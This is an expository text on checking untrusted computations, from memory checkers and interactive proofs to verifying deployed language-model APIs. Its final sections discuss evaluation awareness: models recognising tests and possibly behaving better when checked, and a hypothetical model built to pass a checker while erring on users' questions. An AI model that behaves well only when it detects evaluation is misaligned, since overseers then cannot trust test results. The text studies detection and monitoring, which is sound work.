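A simple offline checker can store a time stamp with each entry. To read an entry, it fetches the value and stamp, checks that the stamp is in the past, and writes the value back with the current time. To store a new value, it fetches the old one first. After the last request, it reads every entry once more. If the memory has worked correctly, the list of everything written (address, value and time) contains exactly the same items as the list of everything read.

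If the memory ever returns an out-of-date item, the lists of reads and writes can't match. The first read of an entry can only match the item that was there at the start, since nothing else has an earlier stamp. The second read can then only match the item written after the first, and so on. An old item returned a second time therefore appears too often in the list of reads.

The lists are too long for the checker's small private memory, so it keeps a running product for each list instead. It picks a secret random number z modulo a large prime p, encodes each item as a number e, and multiplies the list's product by (z − e). For two different lists of N items, the products agree for at most N of the p possible values of z. Nothing the checker writes depends on z, so the memory being checked has no information about it. The private memory holds only z, the two products and a clock. For a billion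 one-bit entries, seven billion requests and a prime above 2⁶⁴, the checker misses an error with probability below one in a billion.

The final pass over the whole memory is only worthwhile after a long series of requests. Naor and Rothblum report that the 1991 work achieved a constant average number of queries per request over long series, with a private memory of O(log n + log 1/ε) bits, where ε is the probability of error. Later work by Dwork, Naor, Rothblum and Vaikuntanathan extended this to short series. The checker needs extra information in the public memory, such as time stamps, to keep the number of queries low. Miklós Ajtai proved that if the checker can store only the user's file there and its private memory is logarithmic in size, the number of queries must grow as a power of n.

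### The price of immediate detection

Online checking takes far more resources. Naor and Rothblum describe a construction that splits the file into chunks of q bits and keeps a short fingerprint of each chunk in the private memory. To retrieve a bit, the checker reads the whole chunk containing that bit and checks it against the stored fingerprint. To store a bit, it does the same check, then changes the bit and updates the fingerprint.

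A simple fingerprint uses five secret random strings of q bits. For each string, the checker records whether the chunk has an odd or even number of 1s in the positions where the string has a 1. By the same argument as for Freivalds' check, two different chunks give the same result for one string with probability 1/2, and for all five with probability 1/32, or about 3%. If a million-bit file is split into chunks of 1,000 bits, the strings take up 5,000 bits and the fingerprints another 5,000, so the private memory is 1% of the size of the file. Each request involves reading 1,000 bits.

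Until the memory first returns an altered chunk, nothing it has received depends on the secret strings, so adapting before then doesn't help it. That first alteration passes with probability 1/32. If it passes, the same pattern of changes will also leave the fingerprint of any other chunk unchanged, so the memory can reuse it without being caught. The probability that the checker ever accepts an altered chunk is therefore 1/32 in total, not 1/32 for each alteration, provided that the user stops at the first BUGGY.

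Let s be the number of private bits and q the number of bits that the checker reads for each request. In Naor and Rothblum's version, which uses fingerprint functions with shorter descriptions, s × q is proportional to n unless q is very large. They prove that no online checker can improve on this by more than a constant factor against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The 1991 paper proved this only for checkers that store nothing extra in the public memory. The new bound holds whatever the checker stores there and however many queries it makes when the user changes the file. A user with a trillion-bit file and a million bits of private memory should therefore expect to read roughly a million bits to retrieve one.

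The proof uses a communication problem. Alice and Bob each have an n-bit string, and each sends one message to Carol, who has to decide whether the strings are equal. László Babai and Peter Kimmel had shown that if Alice and Bob share no random bits, the product of their message lengths must be at least a constant times n. Naor and Rothblum extend this bound to a setting where Bob gets his string only after Alice has published a short public message. They then turn any online checker into such a protocol. Roughly, Alice's message takes the place of the private memory, and Bob's takes the place of the bits that the checker reads. Bob doesn't know the checker's secret, so part of the proof shows that an adversary who watches the checker for long enough can learn where it is likely to read next.

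Error-correcting codes do not beat this bound, even though some let us test or repair data by reading only a few bits. They rely on most of the data being intact, much as the linear corrector needs an error rate below 1/4. A hostile memory can replace everything with a valid encoding of a different file, and a test that reads only the public memory cannot detect the change.

Cryptography beats the bound by assuming that the adversary has limited computing power. If one-way functions exist, a private memory the size of a cryptographic key is enough, with a number of queries proportional to log n. One way to do this is with a hash tree. The checker computes a short code, called a hash, for each pair of neighbouring entries, then for each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single hash at the top. It keeps only the top hash and leaves the rest in the public memory. To verify one entry out of a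 million, it recomputes the 20 hashes on the path from that entry to the top. The adversary may read the top hash, as long as it can't change it, because passing off a false entry would require finding different data with the same hash.

Naor and Rothblum also show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If any efficient online checker can keep s × q below a certain constant fraction of n, even if only against polynomial-time adversaries, then one-way functions exist, at least in a weaker form that is infeasible to invert for infinitely many input lengths.

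## How can a solver be forced to answer as a fixed function?

Unless EXP = PSPACE, no checker for an EXP-complete problem works against every adaptive solver, and the self-correctors described so far fail against adaptive solvers too. A user who needs these tools must make the solver answer as a fixed function, or at least detect when it doesn't. Questions alone can't ensure this, so the user must also constrain the solver, for example by controlling its machine, limiting its memory or computing power, or preventing several copies of it from communicating.

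### Resetting the solver before each question

The most direct method is to save the solver's complete state before the first question and restore it before each later one. If a question can't be understood without earlier answers, the verifier includes those answers in the question. Each answer can then depend only on the question and any random bits the solver draws.

If the saved state includes the seed of the solver's random number generator, the solver always gives the same answer to the same question, so it is a fixed function, though one chosen at random. If the solver draws new random bits after each reset, it is only memoryless, and the verifier must also store its answers, as explained earlier.

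A reset replaces the fixed-solver assumption with the assumption that the saved state contains everything that can influence an answer. Restoring a program's memory does not undo changes to its files, clear a cache on another machine or reset the system clock. It also does not cool an overheated processor, which would keep returning incorrect output after each restart.

The total time depends on how long each restart takes. At two seconds each, the 29,000 or so runs of Warmbrand's tester for modular multiplication would take about 16 hours. Each product the user then wanted to correct would take another 332 runs, or 11 minutes.

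### When some memory survives the reset

A reset can still work if it misses a few bits. Kilian and Rubinfeld study a solver that loses all but s bits of its memory before each question, and they show how to adapt a proof for memoryless solvers to work against it. Their motivations were the evolving hardware faults and side effects mentioned earlier, as well as credit cards. Some identification protocols need two cards that can't communicate while a machine queries them. Their result allows a single card to replace the two if its memory is small enough.

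The verifier needs to know s in advance. It then does the following:

1. Take a proof or checker that works for fixed solvers, and repeat it until its error is at most 2^(−s)/6. Let m be the total number of questions.
2. Put these questions to the solver, record the answers, and reject if the proof or checker rejects.
3. Pick one of the m questions at random, ask it again, and reject if the answer has changed. Do this 3m times.
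4. Accept if the solver has passed every test.

Such a solver amounts to 2^s fixed functions. If the claim is false, any one of these functions, answering alone throughout step 2, would pass with probability at most 2^(−s)/6. By a union bound, the probability that the verifier draws coins with which at least one of them would pass is at most 1/6.

With any other coins, every function would fail step 2 on its own. If the solver passes, its conversation must therefore differ from the one each function would have produced. The verifier's coins are the same in both conversations, so the first difference must be an answer. Each function thus disagrees with the record on at least one of the m questions. Whichever function the solver is using when the verifier repeats a question, the repeat exposes the solver with probability at least 1/m. The probability that all 3m repeats fail to expose it is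 at most e^(−3), or about 5%. The total error is below 22%, and ten runs of the whole procedure reduce it to less than one in a million.

However, the method requires many questions. Suppose a checker asks 20 questions, always passes a correct program and misses a wrong answer at most half the time. Against a solver with 1,000 bits (125 bytes) of memory, the verifier must run the checker 1,003 times, which takes 20,060 questions, and then ask 60,180 more in step 3, for a total of about 80,000. For a solver with a megabyte of memory, the total is about 640 million.

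The argument also covers a solver that reads a clock, as long as its rule for using the clock is fixed in advance. Such a solver may have a different set of 2^s functions at each of the 3m moments when the verifier repeats a question. The verifier must therefore reduce the error in step 1 by a further factor of 3m, which takes only about 16 more repetitions of the checker in the example. Extra memory is a much bigger problem, because a solver that can store the whole conversation can look up its earlier answers and pass every repeat.

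Repeated questions can make an honest solver fail if it answers at random. This can't happen with a yes-or-no problem, where a correct program always gives the same answer to the same question. For other cases, Kilian and Rubinfeld prove a second theorem that doesn't require repeated questions. If the verifier erases all but s bits of the solver's memory t times, those bits can increase the solver's chance of success by a factor of at most 2^(st).

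In the proof, a solver with no memory randomly guesses the s surviving bits after each erasure, then acts as a solver that kept those bits would. Its guesses are all right across t erasures with probability 2^(−st), so it succeeds at least that fraction of the time.

With s = 10 and t = 20, the factor 2^(st) is 2^200. The verifier can keep the error near one in a million by using a proof that errs against memoryless solvers with probability at most 2^(−220). Repeating the proof in a row doesn't help unless its error ε is already below 2^(−st), because k runs involve k times as many erasures and the bound becomes (ε·2^(st))^k. The verifier has to reduce the error without asking more questions. Some tests based on polynomials allow this if the verifier draws its random numbers from a larger range.

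### Comparing separated copies

A user who can't control the solver's memory may still be able to run several copies of it that can't communicate with each other. If the copies are certain to be identical, asking a new copy each question has the same effect as resetting the solver. But a dishonest supplier might deliver copies that differ, so the verifier needs to compare their answers.

Fortnow and colleagues do this with a large number of copies. Suppose the checker asks Q questions, and choose a group size g:

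1. Put 4Qg copies in a random order.
2. Put each of the checker's questions to the next g copies in that order.
3. If all g copies agree, pass their answer to the checker. If they don't, reject.

Each copy answers at most one question, so its answer can't depend on earlier questions. For each possible question, let a table F record the answer that most of the copies would give, or an arbitrary answer if there is no majority. F is a fixed function, so the checker is sound if every answer it receives comes from F.

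The copies can do better only if some group unanimously gives an answer that differs from F. At most half of the copies (2Qg) would give any such answer. At least 3Qg copies are still unused when the verifier picks a group, so each member of the group is one of those 2Qg with probability at most 2/3. The whole group therefore gives the same answer differing from F with probability at most (2/3)^g, and this happens on any of the Q questions with probability at most Q·(2/3)^g. Fortnow and colleagues set g = n and Q = n^k for inputs of length n, and get a total error below (n^k + 1)(2/3)^n, including the error of the original proof.

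For a checker with 20 questions, groups of 25 bring the chance of an undetected departure from F below 0.1%. The user needs 2,000 copies, but only 500 of them answer questions.

Babai and colleagues describe a simpler version with two copies. The verifier asks the first copy all Q questions, then asks the second copy one of them, chosen at random. The second copy receives only one question in the round, so its possible answers form a fixed table. If the first copy's answers all match this table, they are the answers of a fixed function, and the checker's guarantee applies. If any answer doesn't match, the verifier picks a mismatched question with probability at least 1/Q.

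With 20 questions, a single inconsistency therefore goes undetected in a round with probability at most 19/20. Ignoring the checker's own error, the probability that the copies go undetected in all 135 rounds is below 0.1%. A one-in-a-million chance that the checker errs against a fixed table raises the bound for each round only from 0.95 to 0.950001. The 135 rounds take 2,835 questions.

The bound of 19/20 applies to each round regardless of what happened in earlier ones. The copies may keep a record of all previous rounds, and Babai and colleagues point out that the copies may even communicate between rounds. The user only has to prevent them from communicating during a round.

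With two copies, the total number of questions grows with the square of Q, the number the checker asks. Warmbrand's tester and corrector together ask about 29,300 questions, which must all go in one round because the copies may change their table between rounds. Reducing the chance of escape to 0.1% would take about six billion questions with two copies. The version with many copies would take about 1.3 million, but the user would need a pool of five million copies.

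Sending the questions for all the rounds at once would save time, but the error may not shrink as fast as it does when the rounds are played one after another. Fortnow and colleagues originally assumed that it would, and they had to withdraw two results when they found that this was wrong. Suppose the verifier sends each of two copies a random bit, and both must name the same copy and the bit it received. One of them has to guess the other's bit, so they win at most half the time. If the verifier plays two of these games at once, the copies can agree to name copy 1 in the first game and copy 2 in the second. Copy 1 gives its bit from the first game in both answers, and copy 2 gives its bit from the second game in both. They win both games whenever those two bits are equal, which is half the time, compared with at most a quarter if the games are played one after another.

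Running copies of a program and comparing their answers is also a common way to look for wrong answers. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, object that this assumes the copies fail independently, while cloud providers often run the same hardware and software. Their objection applies to users who treat agreement as evidence that an answer is right. In the methods above, agreement is only evidence that the answers come from a single table, which the checker then searches for errors. The checker can deal with a bug that all the copies share as it would any other wrong entry in the table.

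Communication between the copies is much more harmful. If the second copy can read the first copy's replies in a shared cache, it can repeat them, and the verifier will never find a contradiction. Even the time at which a question arrives could carry a message. Babai and colleagues prevent this by fixing a timetable in which the time and recipient of each message depend only on the length of the input.

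### Committing to the answers in advance

With a single solver that remembers everything, the user can still demand that it settle its answers before it sees the questions. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to do this cheaply with a hash tree, and Silvio Micali developed the idea in *Computationally Sound Proofs*. The memory checker described earlier built a hash tree over its own data. Here the solver builds the tree:

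1. The solver writes down its answer to every possible question, builds a hash tree over this table and sends the verifier the top hash.
2. The verifier tosses its coins and sends its questions.
3. The solver returns the entry for each question with the hashes that the verifier needs to check it against the top hash, as the memory checker did.

To change an answer after step 1, the solver would need to find a collision, which is two different pieces of data with the same hash. The method therefore replaces the fixed-solver assumption with the assumption that the solver can't find collisions. With 32-byte hashes, each answer from a table of a million entries comes with 640 bytes of hashes.

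This protection is only as strong as the hash function. Micali mentions MD4 as a popular candidate, but cryptographers can now find MD4 collisions in moments. A solver that can find collisions can prepare two versions of an entry with the same hash and choose which to reveal after seeing the question.

The order of the first two steps is also essential. If the solver knows which entries the verifier will read, it can put suitable values there and anything elsewhere. Micali notes that such a solver can deceive the verifier with certainty.

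For most problems, nobody could carry out step 1. A program that takes 100-bit inputs has about 10^30 possible inputs, and writing down all the answers at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. Kilian and Micali avoid this by having the solver commit to a proof about one answer instead of a table of all its answers.

In Micali's version, the solver runs a specified program on the input x and records the program's full state after every step. This history shows that the program outputs y, and its length depends on the running time instead of the number of possible inputs. The solver rewrites the history in a redundant form, much like the encoded colouring described earlier, and builds the hash tree over the result. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) explains that some such device is necessary because a proof of this kind is convincing only if the prover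 can't change it once the verifier starts to read, which is hard to guarantee over a network.

A program checker tests whether y is the right answer to a problem, without needing to know how the solver found it. The committed history shows only that a particular program outputs y on x, so the proof will still verify if a bug in that program makes y wrong.

Micali also removes the conversation. The solver feeds its top hash into another hash function and uses the result in place of the verifier's coins, so it can produce the whole proof alone. Suppose a false proof passes with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million. In a conversation, the verifier sees every failed attempt. But a dishonest solver working alone can try a million different top hashes and send only one that passes. The probability must therefore be much smaller, for example 1/2^100, so that the solver can't make enough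 attempts to find a false proof that passes.

Micali's security proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function whose values are all independent and random. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that later work has cast serious doubt on whether any actual function can stand in for the random oracle when replacing the verifier's coins. Proofs that rely on fixed answers seem hard to avoid in this setting, because *Barriers for Succinct Arguments in the Random Oracle Model*, by Chiesa and Yogev, shows that any short argument of this type can be turned into an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover sends long messages that it can't change and the verifier reads only selected entries.

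For many years, the cost of writing out the redundant proof made the method useless in practice. Walfish and Blumberg estimated in 2015 that early constructions would have taken thousands of years to run. They credit Yuval Ishai and colleagues with a drastic simplification for proofs that are linear functions. In such a proof, the solver holds a list of numbers u, each question is a list q of the same length, and the right answer is q·u, the sum of the products of matching entries. The full table would contain an answer for every possible q, but the solver only has to store u. The commitment takes two steps:

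1. The verifier picks a random list r and sends it in encrypted form. The encryption allows arithmetic on hidden numbers, so the solver can return r·u, still encrypted, without learning r.
2. The verifier picks a secret random number α and sends the lists q and r + αq. The answer to the second list should equal r·u plus α times the answer to q.

A solver that changes its answer to q must change its other answer by α times as much, but it has no access to α. The verifier's preparations take a lot of computation, so the systems that Walfish and Blumberg describe spread that work over many runs of the same program on different inputs.

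### Weaker assumptions for programs that use little memory

Kilian's method needs collision-resistant hash functions, a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, shows that one-way functions are enough for programs that use little memory.

Rothblum starts from a protocol that takes very little work but rarely catches a false claim. The solver claims that a program ends in a certain state after T steps, and it sends the program's state at the halfway point. The verifier tosses a coin to decide which half to examine, and they repeat this until only one step is left, which the verifier checks. For a million steps, this takes 20 rounds. A dishonest solver can make only one half false in each round, so the verifier catches it only by choosing the false half all 20 times, which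 has a chance of about one in a million.

In the new protocol, the solver sends a table of many intermediate states instead of one. The two sides replace the claim about all the segments between these states with a new claim about at most half of them. If the old claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too, so the verifier can shorten the computation without losing the error. The solver can adapt its messages throughout, so the protocol doesn't need a commitment to the whole history.

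For a program that runs for T steps and uses S bits of memory, the communication in Rothblum's protocol is S times a polynomial in log T and the length of the cryptographic key. In Kilian's protocol, the communication doesn't depend on S. Kilian's protocol also takes a constant number of rounds, while the number in Rothblum's grows as a power of log T. Kilian's covers problems whose answers have certificates, and Rothblum's covers only deterministic programs. Rothblum's weaker assumption is therefore most attractive for long computations that use little memory.

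The same paper gives a protocol with no cryptographic assumptions, in which the verifier's work grows as S·exp(O(√log T)). The exponential factor grows more slowly than any fixed power of T but faster than any power of log T. Chen and colleagues independently obtained the same bound in 2026, improving on a 2025 result by Berger and colleagues.

### Encrypting the questions

Another approach uses one solver in place of several separated copies. The verifier encrypts each question under a different key and sends all the questions together. *Fully homomorphic encryption*, which allows any computation on encrypted data, lets the solver compute an encrypted answer to each question without learning the question. The verifier decrypts the answers and checks them as if they came from separate copies.

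The encryption does stop information from passing between the questions. If the answer to question 1 depended noticeably on question 2, someone who held only the first key could decrypt that answer and learn something about question 2, which would break the encryption under the second key. A set of answers is *no-signalling* if the answers to any group of questions reveal nothing about the other questions.

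No-signalling answers can still be linked in ways that answers from separated copies can't. Suppose each question is a single bit, and the verifier accepts if the answers differ when both questions are 1 and are equal otherwise. Two fixed tables of answers can satisfy this rule for at most three of the four pairs of questions, because the three pairs that require equal answers force all the entries in both tables to be the same, which breaks the rule for the fourth pair. A strategy that chooses both answers together can always win by tossing a coin for the first answer and setting the second to whatever the rule requires. Each answer alone is still a fair coin toss, independent of the other question, so the security of the encryption doesn't rule out this strategy.

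*Spooky Interaction and its Discontents* (Dwork, Naor and Rothblum, 2016) studies these "spooky" links. William Aiello and colleagues suggested in 2000 that encrypted questions might give short two-message arguments for every problem in NP, but Dwork and colleagues report that extensive efforts had failed to produce such arguments. They show that, under standard assumptions, a sound interactive proof can become unsound when the verifier encrypts its messages in this way. They also show that encryption is safe when the verifier uses very little memory and keeps no secrets from one round to the next. This case covers every problem in NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly.

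Yael Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum designed multi-prover proofs that remain sound against every no-signalling strategy. Encrypting the questions guarantees no-signalling, so these proofs stay sound when a single solver answers them all. Goldwasser and colleagues report that this works for any polynomial-time computation. If the computation takes t steps, the verifier's work grows only as a power of log t.

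A no-signalling solver may not have any single table behind its answers. Roughly, the soundness proof therefore considers only a few values from the computation at a time. The verifier knows the input, so the solver's values for it must be right. Each later value follows from a few earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the verifier's tests make the solver obey that rule for any small set of values. If the earlier values are almost certainly right, so is the next one, and the argument continues to the output. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum use a redundant encoding of each stage to keep errors from accumulating.

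This argument needs a deterministic computation, in which each step has only one right result. A certificate such as a colouring has no such sequence of steps, and two parts of it can each look valid even when no complete colouring exists. Proofs that rely only on the no-signalling conditions also can't go beyond EXP, while proofs with fixed tables reach NEXP. The no-signalling conditions are linear equations in the probabilities of the possible answers, so we can find a dishonest solver's best chance of success by linear programming, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints. The program has exponentially many variables and can be solved in exponential time, which gives the EXP limit.

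Encrypted questions also require a lot of computation from the solver, which has to run its whole program on encrypted data. Walfish and Blumberg left such systems out of their survey because they still seemed to require too much computation. For short questions, the verifier can instead use *private information retrieval*, which fetches one entry from a table without revealing which entry it was. The solver prepares a table of its replies to all possible questions, and the verifier retrieves the ones it wants.

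Goldwasser and colleagues use this technique to turn an interactive proof into a single challenge and reply. Their original proof needs no assumption about the prover's memory or computing power, and it is efficient for computations that split into many parallel parts. Each of the prover's messages depends on only a few of the verifier's latest random bits, so the table of possible replies has polynomial size. The verifier can prepare its challenge before it knows the input or the problem and post it on a web page. Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that the method is sound if the verifier uses the same challenge more than once.

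## Does a deployed AI model answer as a fixed function?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes from all the text so far, its *context*, how likely each possible token is to come next. This computation depends on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. A decoding rule then picks the next token. At "temperature zero" it always picks the most likely one, and at higher temperatures it picks at random, favouring likelier tokens.

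With frozen weights and temperature zero, the model is a fixed function of its whole context, not of the latest question alone. The context also includes the earlier conversation, any documents or tool results the software has inserted, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user often can't see.

If the user opens a new session for each question and the system prompt stays the same, only the question varies, and the model meets the fixed-solver assumption. The assumption fails if the user asks everything in one conversation. For example, the linear corrector's questions 40 and 45 would then appear in the same context and reveal that the user wants f(5).

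The model is still a fixed function of the whole conversation, but this doesn't satisfy the fixed-solver assumption. Every deterministic prover in an ordinary interactive proof is also a fixed function of the whole conversation, and its answers can depend on earlier questions in any way.

Starting a new session also isn't enough to make the model answer as a fixed function if it can store information elsewhere. Some products save notes from one session and insert them into the next, and a model with access to tools may be able to write a file and read it later. These notes and files can change the model's answers even though its weights stay frozen, so the user has to clear or restore them before each question.

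A temperature above zero causes less trouble. If the software draws new random numbers for every answer, a model that gets each question in a fresh session is a memoryless solver, and the verifier only has to store the answers to repeated questions.

### Why identical questions get different answers

In practice, even temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The lab got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave "New York City".

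The differences come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the lab's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but adding 0.1 to (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user can't control other users' requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

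In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent 20,000 very short prompts to each of nine small models. They sent each prompt three times at temperature zero, mixed with simulated traffic from other users. Depending on the model, the first token of the response differed across the three runs for between 105 and 1,182 prompts (about 0.5% to 6%).

A model that answers YES or NO immediately is therefore stable on most questions. Models that reason at length before answering are less stable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that changing the batch size or the number or type of chips can alter their early tokens and lead to a different chain of reasoning, which affects accuracy. However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) compared 1,000 responses to the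 same prompt with identical random seeds and found that they diverged at only a few positions.

This variation is mostly random but memoryless, because server load depends on other people's traffic and not on the verifier's earlier questions. Questions that arrive close together share similar conditions, so errors in their answers may be correlated, as with the overheated processor described earlier. But if the verifier's questions don't affect the load, the errors can't be targeted at a particular input.

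Real servers can break this independence. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only some of their components. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, note that the choice of components can depend on the other text the server is processing at the same time. If the verifier sends all its questions at once, the answer to one could therefore depend on the other questions.

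Servers also save the intermediate results for a piece of text and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. Thinking Machines Lab explains that this can change the order of additions too, so an earlier question can slightly affect the answer to a later one. The rounding difference changes which token the model picks only when two tokens nearly tie, but a proof that requires strict independence doesn't cover this case.

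The operator can remove most of this variation by rewriting the server's arithmetic so that the order of additions doesn't depend on the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server took 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 short requests to a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the same method.

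### Models that change behind the same name

Most users reach a model through a provider's API and can't see which weights the provider is using. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. The providers said each endpoint served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. The test collects answers to about 25 prompts from the endpoint and from the published weights, then checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed the test.

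A provider that always serves a compressed version of Llama is still serving a fixed function, so a program checker works as well on it as on the original. But a user who measured the error rate of the published weights measured a different function from the one answering the questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found similar mismatches among unofficial resellers, including one whose "GPT-5" gave answers statistically distinct from those of the official model.

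In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked changes in 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for the next token. They compared each day's average with the previous day's and flagged only large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

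The method in the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues detects changes to a model from its answers alone, without token probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. After even a small change to the model, one token usually becomes clearly more likely, so a prompt that used to give two different answers gives only one. In 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes on 53 mostly low-priced endpoints, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. One of these matched a provider's public notice that it had started sending requests for one Mistral model to another model.

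These changes happen over time, so the harm they do depends on how long the user relies on an old measurement. At 0.86 changes a year, spread evenly, an endpoint has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing in any given hour and a 7% chance over a month. Accidental changes therefore pose little risk to a user who runs a self-tester and then corrects answers within the hour, but much more to one who relies on last month's test.

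A deployed model's weights may stay the same while other parts of the system change. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with system prompts altered by rogue employees or faulty updates. They also mention software faults at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that went unnoticed for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

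A provider could also switch models from one request to the next. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test to detect providers that save money by sending a random fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings, such as the temperature, tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few that stand out, so the test adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

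On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers also simulated dishonest providers by mixing in answers from other models. When 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one setting where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no success in the same company's comparison.

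Randomly substituting a weaker model for the advertised one cheats the customer but has little effect on a self-corrector. If the provider makes an independent random choice for each request, the two models together form one memoryless solver. Suppose the advertised model errs on 1% of random questions, the substitute errs on 10%, and the provider diverts one request in ten. The overall error rate is 1.9%, so each of the linear corrector's votes is wrong with probability at most 3.8%. With eleven votes, the majority is wrong with probability at most about one in a million, roughly 40 times the bound for the advertised model alone. This bound would no longer hold if the provider chose which requests to divert based on the customer's earlier questions, because the solver would then be adaptive.

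### Checking that an answer came from a particular model

The tests above compare many answers statistically, so they can miss a provider who tampers with only a few. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, checks answers token by token. The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed. The decoding rule uses the seed to generate a random number for every possible token, adds these numbers, scaled by the temperature, to the model's scores, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same weights, context and seed can repeat the calculation to find which token the rule should have picked.

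Over 98% of tokens match exactly. When a token doesn't match, rounding usually leaves only two or three plausible alternatives, and the method measures how far the provider's token scored below the winning one. To test the method, Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model by storing each weight in four bits, which can slightly change its behaviour. After 300 tokens, a randomly chosen sample from the compressed model looked more suspicious than an honest one over 99.9% of the time.

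If the provider passes such checks, its answers come from a function that the weights and seed determined in advance, apart from near-ties. This supports the fixed-solver assumption, provided the context is the right one. But the verifier needs a trusted copy of the weights, which the public doesn't have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. A verifier with the weights could run the model itself instead, but checking existing text is often three to five times faster than generating it, and the verifier can check a random sample. The method shows which model gave an answer, but not whether the answer is right.

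Providers can instead send short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues' version detects four-bit compression from only two tokens, but they point out a loophole in all such methods. A dishonest provider can write any text, run the model on it and send the resulting fingerprints, which will match the text even though the model didn't generate it.

Cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees about the calculation but are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token to prove the output of a model with seven billion weights.

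### Recognising a test is not the same as adapting

Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise a monitoring service's questions and give consistent answers only to those. Models themselves can also recognise tests, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model that recognises a test from the current prompt alone is still a fixed function, even though it answers prompts that look like tests differently from other prompts. Evaluation awareness is easy to confuse with adaptivity because in both cases a solver seems to behave well only when someone is checking.

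Suppose a model is a fixed function that is always right on test prompts and wrong on 10% of users' questions. A program checker's guarantee covers this model, because it covers every fixed function, including one designed to deceive the checker. A test would correctly measure an error rate of zero on the test prompts, but it would not measure the error rate on users' questions.

For linear functions, a fixed solver can't exploit evaluation awareness, because the self-tester and the self-corrector both send questions that are individually uniformly random. A question such as 45 looks the same in either stage, so a fixed function has the same error rate in both. This protection doesn't extend to ordinary requests to an AI model, because nobody has a general method for turning them into random questions that look just like test prompts.

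A fixed function gets a fixed set of prompts wrong. If, for every set of prompts, the share of tests that fall in it is within δ of the share of real requests that do, then the function's error rates on tests and on real requests differ by at most δ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using a model's internal activity. In all six models studied, the classifier at the best layer ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt over 70% of the time. No classifier can do this with probability above 1/2 + δ − δ²/2, so δ must be at least about 0.22 for those prompts. A fixed function could therefore have error rates on the two sets that differ by 22 percentage points.

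A model could do that, but measured effects on behaviour are often smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Another study it cites found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also measures detection separately from changes in behaviour, in 37 open models.

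Anthropic tried to measure the effect by suppressing the internal activity that represents evaluation awareness in its model Claude Opus 4.6. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to the result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model might behave worse with real users than in tests, or checking whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suppression removed a safeguard.

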